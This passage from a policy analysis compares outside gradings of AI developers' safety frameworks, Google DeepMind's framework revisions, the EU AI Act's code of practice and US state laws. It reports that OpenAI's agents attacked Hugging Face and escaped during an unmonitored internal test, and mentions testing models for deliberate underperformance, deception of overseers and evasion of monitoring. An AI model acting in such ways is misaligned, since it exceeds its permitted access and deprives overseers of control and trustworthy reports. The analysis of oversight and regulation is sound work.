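Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, took their criteria from the risk-management model of Campos and colleagues. They gave no marks for a practice that a framework did not mention, and fewer marks for "may" than for "will". The median company scored 18%. A company that combined the best provisions on each point from all twelve companies would have scored 54%, so most could do much better by adopting provisions that others had already written.

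Developers' frameworks are most specific about who makes decisions and least specific about measured results. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. None scored above 10% for setting a numerical target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banking or aviation, but that good methods for setting and measuring levels of AI risk may not exist yet. Many companies have not adopted those governance practices, however. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

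These scores don't measure whether a company follows its framework or whether the practices it describes are any good. A company could earn high marks for defining a threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

Wang and colleagues studied disclosure. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only if a company's own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence would therefore score the same as one that broke it. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the judgements, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%.

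The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, attempted a broader review. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent a survey to nine companies, five of which returned it. Outside experts graded each company in up to six areas and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six areas, so a strength in one can hide a weakness in another. For example, Anthropic's B+ for sharing information and D+ for its readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities average out to a C+, which is also its overall grade.

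Only this index grades results directly, and it does so in just one of its six areas, which covers performance on safety tests, reported incidents and military use. The Institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves, so it assumes that their official reports are true.

### Promises that are easy to check

The White House scores do not fit well with the pattern one might expect, in which companies keep the promises that outsiders can easily check and neglect the vague ones.

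| Commitment | Average score | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Yes |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Yes |
| Study societal risks, protect privacy and children | 55% | Hardly, because the wording sets no standard |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Partly |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 35% | Partly |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Yes |
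| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Hardly, because companies keep security secret |

The labelling score is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The other half averaged 84%. The promise to reward people who report flaws should be the easiest to verify, since a company has to advertise a reward for it to work, yet eight companies scored zero.

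The vaguest commitment got a middling 55% because the graders gave credit for any reasonable step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that such broad promises mean much. A score on a promise this vague, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how companies behave.

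The paper gives two different average scores for protecting model weights because its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while its detailed table shows Palantir with full marks.

On the individual indicators, companies did well where joining or publishing something was enough, and much worse on the parts of each promise most likely to reduce risk. All sixteen companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined the same government-run consortium. Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Eight companies showed that they had hired or invited outsiders to attack their models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that this testing covered every risk the commitment named.

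These findings do not show that the commitments changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to how the first group already worked. They scored only companies that had signed.

### Google DeepMind's framework

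Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) reports using it to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on *critical capability levels*, its name for capability thresholds. To set one, Google works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Each has an earlier *alert threshold*, meant to warn staff that a model may reach the critical level before their next full assessment. Version 3.1 added *tracked capability levels* for some risks that are significant but less than severe.

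When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead raise the alert threshold. Anthropic's first policy similarly allowed the company to replace a test that a model had triggered.

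For a model that reaches a critical level for misuse, two conditions apply:

- Before releasing the model outside the company, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It may take into account that rivals offer equally capable models with few safeguards. This condition does not apply to internal use or further development.
- Google must protect the weights to a recommended level or judge that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models elsewhere.

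A developer could therefore follow this framework and still test a dangerous model internally without the safeguards it would need for release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

Version 3.1 is stricter than before in one respect. Its recommended security for misuse risks now includes protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary. Anthropic had narrowed its own protection against insiders in May 2025.

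Earlier revisions are less clearly improvements. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented version 3.0 as an expansion, and that version did extend coverage of manipulation and misaligned models. But Stelling and colleagues compared it with version 2.0, published seven months earlier, and found that several commitments had become vaguer.

| Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
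|---|---|
| AI research level: progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
| Google will update its safety cases as it learns from attacks on the model and revises its picture of the threats | Google may update them if it considers this necessary |
| Names three internal councils that may review decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
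| No provision about rivals' models | Google may consider how much risk its model adds to that from rivals' models |

Google's change to the AI research level removed a number from an outcome measure. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own research had doubled in speed, which suggests a good reason to remove the number. But Google published no explanation with the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or merely wanted more freedom.

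Outside reviewers disagree about whether Google has promised to stop development under any circumstances. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but a Future of Life Institute reviewer judged that Google had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. METR counted the documents that contained such a provision, while the reviewer assessed whether it would bind the company.

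### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing a *model card*, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to violate promises Google had made to the White House, to the G7 and in Seoul. A Google spokesperson replied that the model had gone through testing before release.

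Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. PauseAI, a campaign group, objected that the card did not mention any external testing. Its *Open Letter Background Information* adds that when reporters asked whether governments had taken part in testing, Google would not say. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust.

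If the spokesperson was right, Google had tested the model, and its only failure was not reporting on it in time. That failure still matters because people were already using the model, and outsiders cannot judge the tests without a report. But Google had called the release a "preview", and the promises did not specify how many days a company had to publish. A deadline counted from the day the public first gets access would have made it clear whether Google was late.

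The promises probably had some effect here. Google published the card soon after journalists, who could cite specific commitments, reported that it was missing. But the burden on Google was small, and it did not withdraw the model while it wrote the card.

### From alert thresholds to Gemini 4

Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reached the alert threshold for weapons in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro also reached the cyberattack threshold that November. Google did not conclude that any of them had reached a critical level. An alert commits Google to further analysis and a plan, so outsiders learn that a model triggered an alert but have little evidence of what changed as a result.

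The thresholds also depend on estimates of harm from weapons, which Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Google uses these estimates to decide which scenarios deserve most attention, which is a sensible use for rough figures.

The company published much more about its next generation of models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". On 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, has about ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone. They cover the critical and tracked levels, testing by outsiders, and whether the model underperformed on purpose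 or noticed that it was being tested.

The criticism of 2025 may partly explain the fuller reporting. But new legal duties in Europe and California arrived in the same period, so the voluntary promises cannot be the only cause.

On 28 October Google announced another model, Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as Google's strongest yet, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity. The framework requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version of an existing model needs one only if it has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for its safety. Google calls Carbon its "next frontier model", which suggests that the stricter rule applies.

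### Whether grading rewards documents over safety

There is a fair amount of evidence that such scores reward good writing. In the SaferAI assessment, Amazon got the highest mark for protecting model weights largely because it described its security over nearly three pages and named its encryption standards. Companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

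Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding. Yet all four had better grades for their safety frameworks than in the Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), so a reader who saw only the grades would think the promises had become stronger. Anthropic rose from a C to a B- in the year it gave up its commitment to pause. The frameworks had become more detailed in other ways, and the grades are not strictly comparable because the Institute had changed some of its indicators and reviewers.

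The index also gives companies credit for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though neither makes their current models safer.

Two failures came to light in the summer of 2026, after the index had finished gathering evidence on 3 June. OpenAI, which the index ranked first for risk assessment, had agents that attacked Hugging Face in July during an unmonitored internal test. Anthropic, which ranked first overall, disclosed in August that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations. Graders who relied on published material could not have found that gap before the disclosure.

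The reviewers' written comments were more informative than their grades. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for finishing outside tests only after staff had been using a model widely, and recommended that it assess the risks of internal use first. A reviewer for the 2025 edition had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time. Both comments identified the weakness behind the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment doesn't reflect either one.

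Stelling and colleagues reply that a framework is a formal commitment, while a model card describes what a company did once. They designed their criteria around practices they think companies should document publicly, so a low score means the framework as written probably describes inadequate risk management. They accept that these scores may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate one that breaks its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. Stelling and colleagues also argue that a detailed promise gives regulators something to enforce, particularly where the law allows fines against companies that break their own frameworks.

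Wang and colleagues reply that companies should publish evidence that they keep their public promises. Secrecy about security is sometimes justified, but at least one company had met each of their indicators on protecting model weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. The Future of Life Institute does count harm. It gave xAI a failing grade on current harms after reports that the company's chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

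These reasons justify grading documents, but not treating the grades as a measure of safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise finds little evidence about how well companies' risk-management measures work in practice. To test whether grades reflect safety, researchers would have to compare them with later failures, but so far too few companies have been graded and too few failures disclosed.

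Grading can also discourage honesty. Anthropic would lose marks for disclosing its gap, while a company that hid a similar one would not. Graders could reduce the problem by giving companies credit for finding and reporting their own failures, and by penalising failures more heavily when others discover them.

Even without inside access, outside reviewers could also better assess what companies do by recording, for every promise with a date or trigger, whether the company acted and how late it was. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was about three weeks late. Mistral's framework was sixteen months overdue and still outstanding when the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

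## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union now legally requires much of what developers used to promise voluntarily. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Most of the rules are process obligations. Most leading developers have also signed a code of practice that adds a duty not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company decides what "unacceptable" means.

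### Which models the duties cover

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A company can contest the presumption. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. The threshold only determines which companies have duties. In July 2025 it covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

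Article 55 of the Act gives the developers of these models four duties:

- test the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the models and the computers they run on from cyberattack

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much or how strong the protection must be. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to fill in this detail. Its Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet Article 55 some other way. The Code gives less legal protection than a harmonised standard, because following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

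### From framework to incident report

A company that follows the chapter goes through seven steps.

1. It writes a safety framework, which sets out its limits, the safeguards due at each one, and a forecast of when its models will pass the highest level they have reached so far. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies each model's risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The company must also look for others, such as risks to public health.
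3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating the probability and severity.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it holds the model back or restricts it, adds safeguards, and repeats steps 2 to 4.
5. It maintains its safeguards against misuse and theft for as long as the model needs them.
6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong.
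7. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents.

The Code's rules on testing are fairly demanding. Testers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely attackers could, which addresses the weak prompting that Anthropic found in its own tests in 2024. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than an earlier one or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can check the company's interpretation of the results.

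A company acting in good faith can send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. Google took about that long to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Model Report goes to the regulator, and the public gets a summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Under these rules, actual harm triggers a process obligation, but the Code does not limit how many incidents a company may have.

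### Who sets the numbers

| What the rule measures | Who sets the level | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | The law | The duties on systemic risk apply |
| Model capability | The company | The company applies the safeguards it chose for that level |
| Estimated risk, with a margin for error | The company | The company may not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
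| Strength of the attackers that security must withstand | The Code sets a minimum and the company adds to it | The company must strengthen its security |
| Days taken to report an incident | The Code | The company breaks its commitment |

The Code calls capability thresholds *systemic risk tiers*. They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so a company whose model passes the top tier has to define a higher one. The company's framework must also outline the safeguards for each tier. OpenAI's 2025 framework had not specified the safeguards for a Critical model.

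To decide whether a model can go ahead, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm as well as assigning risk tiers. Under the Code, it can calculate a percentage or give its estimate in words, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high impact".

The company must then leave a *safety margin* for improvements after testing, weaknesses in the tests, and safeguards that fail. The margin must be "appropriate" but need not be a number. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer was numerical. OpenAI's example is that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out, which is a rule of judgement.

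Under the Code, which Anthropic signed, a company may not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, whatever its rivals do. On paper, this duty is stronger than the two narrow promises to delay that remain in Anthropic's own policy. But a company with lenient criteria for acceptable risk will rarely have to stop, and the Code leaves open whether a company can count only the risk its model adds to that from rivals' models.

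CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that companies choose their own limits but values the requirement to write them down in advance. It thinks this prevents a company from adjusting its risk tolerance just before a release. The protection is weaker than CSET suggests, because the Code lets a company update its framework and sets no waiting period between an update and a release. The company must record how and why it changed the framework and send the AI Office the new text within five business days. Google published no explanation when it loosened parts of its framework in September 2025. Under the Code, it would have to give one to the AI Office, though not necessarily to the public.

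Security is the only area where the Code itself sets a level of protection. A company must at least plan for an attack by a team of about ten experienced professionals who have no existing access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on the attempt. It must also plan for hostile insiders, including senior staff. The insider requirement is stricter than Anthropic's standard of May 2025. Google's later decision to cover insiders may reflect the Code, though the timing alone does not show that.

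The Code also lets a company skip the independent tests and the public summary if a new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on quick benchmarks and the company sees no new way for it to cause harm. This spares companies from repeating work on minor models. But the company chooses the benchmarks, and a model released before the Code came out can serve as the reference even if the AI Office never received a report on it.

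### How far this is a process regime

Seven of the ten commitments are process obligations. They cover writing the framework, identifying risks, analysing them, reporting on models, assigning responsibility, reporting incidents and keeping records. A company can fulfil all of these and still release a dangerous model, although fulfilling them well would make the danger harder to overlook.

The commitment on responsibility is the purest example of a process obligation. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* to explain how companies should interpret the commitment. The report includes a detailed checklist for dividing up four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing assurance. One way to comply is to give the monitoring role to a senior executive who does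 not also run research or products. That could help a sceptic inside the company to object, but it does not make any particular level of risk unlawful.

The other three commitments are mixed. The misuse commitment is a performance standard without a number. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against people trying to defeat them. The security commitment combines the minimum attacker with specific techniques, such as strong encryption and reviews of access at least every six months. Requiring these techniques is technology-based regulation, though a company may substitute others that achieve the same objective. The acceptable risk commitment bases the release decision on an outcome measure that the company defines.

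Where the Code sets no number, it often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and practice. If one company develops a much better test, others may therefore have to match it without any change to the text. This is a sensible way to regulate a fast-moving field, but the AI Office needs enough expertise to recognise the state of the art and to say when a company has fallen behind.

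The Code is management-based regulation with a central stop rule. Because of that rule, the Code requires more than paperwork, but how often the rule applies depends on quantitative or qualitative criteria that the companies set.

### Who signed and what they published

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that the Commission has said it will send non-signatories more requests for information and expect more detail.

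Mistral signed the Code but had published no framework by June 2026. It may have sent one to the AI Office confidentially, which the Code would allow.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, nine months after the duties began and two months before they became enforceable. It serves as OpenAI's public summary for the EU and as its framework under California's law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to legal duties.

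Comparing the two texts largely confirms this. The top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, and the tiers for biological and chemical weapons also follow the older thresholds. The new text adds harmful manipulation and a broader set of tiers for loss of control, which cover whether a model can deceive its overseers and evade monitoring. OpenAI calls most of this new material exploratory.

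In places, the public document promises less than the Code requires:

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | The company must define measurable tiers | No tiers yet |
| Outside evaluators | The company will have them test the model, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Scope | The whole life of a model, including development | Released models, and some internal uses |

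The full version that OpenAI gave the AI Office may close these gaps. OpenAI also argues, reasonably, that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing beforehand. If so, the Code requires developers to measure manipulation before anyone knows how to do it usefully.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by models and loss of control, as well as how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said much of it built on practices it had followed for years. Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept its own safety policy as a separate document.

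Most of this material was old because the Code's drafters borrowed from existing frameworks. In the month the Code came out, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the Code's measures to what companies did. The clearest new demand bars a company from delaying the publication of certain independent findings by more than 30 business days, except in rare cases. SaferAI's 2025 assessment found no company framework that promised this.

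### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act gives the Commission three powers over these companies, and Christoph describes the powers as a sequence. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so under Article 92, with access to source code if necessary. It can require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. It can also make a company's promises legally binding and close the case in exchange. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for Google's parent company would exceed €9 billion.

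The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

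The attack on Hugging Face then gave the Commission a concrete case. On 11 September a spokesman said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

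Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Act would not apply at the stage where the most serious known failure happened. The exemption might cover only part of the Hugging Face case, since the attack involved a model that OpenAI had rated and released as well as one it had not. The Code does cover development before release, but it is voluntary.

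By early December, the Commission had not publicly reported using its second or third power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was still questioning the two companies, while civil society groups urged full enforcement. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the Commission's early cases against social media platforms took more than a year to produce a fine.

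Staffing is a more lasting constraint. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Christoph cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. A small team that receives long reports from several companies may only have time to check that each section exists.

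### Enforcing definitions that companies wrote

A larger team would still have to judge companies by the companies' own criteria, as Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. Lena adds that many of these criteria are value judgements that look technical. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a lower capability for the same model. OpenAI also released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and no test result can determine how much loss of monitoring is too much.

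Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where companies make such choices. Each company would state what it decided at each point and why, so the AI Office could compare companies and spot outliers. This would be another process obligation and would not make any choice unlawful. But it would require few resources, and it would address the worst feature of the present system, that two companies can use the same word for different levels of risk.

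There is a good case for letting companies set their own thresholds for now. A regulator would have to rely on the same ambiguous biology tests and unreliable risk estimates, and it knows less about the models. Companies can change a poor threshold in weeks, while amending a law takes years. Requiring each company to justify its thresholds also gives the AI Office several approaches to learn from.

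The argument depends on measurement being immature, but safeguards can be measured more reliably than catastrophic risk. The AI Office could set limits on measures such as the time taken to stop a misbehaving model, while letting companies define their own capability tiers. The Code already does something similar by setting reporting deadlines and specifying the least capable attacker that companies must defend against.

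The AI Office is still building the expertise this would require. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise it on embedded evaluations of the most advanced models.

### Whether the Act changed what developers did

Outsiders can rarely see whether a company acted when it reached one of its tiers, because the full frameworks and Model Reports are confidential. Incident reporting is a partial exception. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. The later demand for more documents suggests that the AI Office had not learned enough from voluntary disclosure.

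The visible burdens are small compared with a delayed release. Companies have written documents, answered questions and assigned responsibilities. OpenAI, for instance, made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU. OpenAI's pauses were a much heavier burden, but the Commission's requests cannot have caused the first pause or the slowdown of Astra, because both began before 24 August. The attack was sufficient reason for both, though approaching enforcement may have added some pressure.

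The dates of the companies' main frameworks also suggest that the Code had a small effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared frameworks with the Code in November 2025, three months after the duties began. At that time, OpenAI's framework dated from April and Anthropic's from May, before the Code existed. Meta, which refused to sign, had updated its framework four days after the Code came out. Meta is not a clean comparison because Article 55 binds it too, but its case suggests that a company can publish a framework without signing the Code.

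OpenAI's two documents offer a better comparison because they show how one company treats risks inside and outside the law's scope. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for its own purposes, has no thresholds for manipulation. The Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation because the EU requires it. California's law cannot be the reason, since CSIS found that American state laws do not require it. The Code therefore made OpenAI address a danger that it had left out of its main framework. So far, however, the resulting section on manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI says monitoring after release is the better remedy. The Model Report for Astra should show whether OpenAI tested for manipulation anyway, but only the AI Office can read it in full.

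## US state laws and federal release decisions

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that consist mainly of process obligations, like the EU's rules, but carry far smaller fines. The federal government has relied on executive orders, export controls and voluntary pledges. In June 2026, one of its orders took two of Anthropic's models off the market, which no state law has done.

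### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above \$500 million. *SB 53* requires these developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

| Duty under SB 53 | Kind of rule |
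|---|---|
| Publish a framework on catastrophic risk | Process obligation |
| Follow that framework | Depends on what the company promised |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model, including the results of risk assessments | Process obligation |
| Send the state assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months | Process obligation |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Process obligation, mostly triggered by harm |
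| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and do not retaliate | Process obligation and a ban |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Ban |

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than \$1 billion in damage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers who already publish the required information in their system cards automatically comply with the reporting duty. That part of the law mostly requires the leading companies to do what they were already doing.

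Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to \$1 million per violation. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) lists a company's failure to follow its own framework among the grounds for a penalty. The law's ban on false statements does not cover a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time (DLA Piper, 2025). The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, unlike California's, grows with the company's turnover.

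Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue, according to the law firm Steptoe. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a failure may have to rely on older, more general laws.

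The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The ban set no numerical threshold, but it would have let a court consider whether a model was safe enough to release. Under the amended law, as in California, a court mainly considers whether the company published what it had to and told the truth. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and New York's fines can reach \$3 million for repeat violations.

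Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that KPMG describes as based on the other two. KPMG suggests the three laws could together become a national standard in practice, though the federal government may challenge some state AI laws in court.

SB 53's compute threshold may soon cause problems. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below the threshold and are not legally "frontier models". The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the difficulty of writing a definition that covers dangerous models without burdening fairly harmless ones. A compute threshold can fail in both ways, because it covers a large, inefficient model and misses a smaller, more capable one.

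### When a company's promise becomes law

SB 53 lets a developer choose its own safeguards, but requires it to write down its rules and makes them enforceable. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," says Tyler Johnston, founder of the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, in Nolan and Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

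The legal risk therefore depends on the wording. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assessing each new model in four categories and assigning it a tier from one to three in each. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has done this by reading the model's system card. The framework also states that OpenAI "may" ask for outside input, which the company cannot violate because it is free not to ask. A cautious lawyer reviewing a framework before publication would remove numbers and deadlines and change "will" to "may".

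Google loosened its own framework in the same month that California's governor signed SB 53, although it may have had other reasons.

A developer can also weaken a precise promise before it becomes inconvenient to keep. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not require the company to wait before releasing a model under the new text. SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, as long as Anthropic explained the change.

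The EU's code of practice, by contrast, requires measurable risk tiers. OpenAI wrote a single document to satisfy both the EU and California, so California can hold OpenAI to the tiers it defined for European regulators. A framework written for the EU need not be public, so other companies could avoid this by writing a detailed one for the EU and a vaguer one for California.

### The complaints against OpenAI

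The Midas Project made its first complaint in February 2026, about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of such models. The watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken both its framework and SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed this model lacked that ability.

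OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff intended. But a law that enforces a company's framework poses little risk to the company if it can settle what the framework means after a complaint. A court might reject the company's reading, especially if the plain text supports a different one, but only if someone brings a case. The dispute also concerned a safeguard that mattered five months later, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

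The second complaint, in September, was about the missing tiers. Nolan and Forlini found that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to the findings it publishes in system cards and frameworks.

The omission matters little for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical under a nearly identical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It matters more for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover. OpenAI promised in May to assess that danger, and its agents escaped in July, but it published no loss-of-control tier with Astra in September. It may have done the assessment privately, but the promise was specific enough for outsiders to notice that the result was missing.

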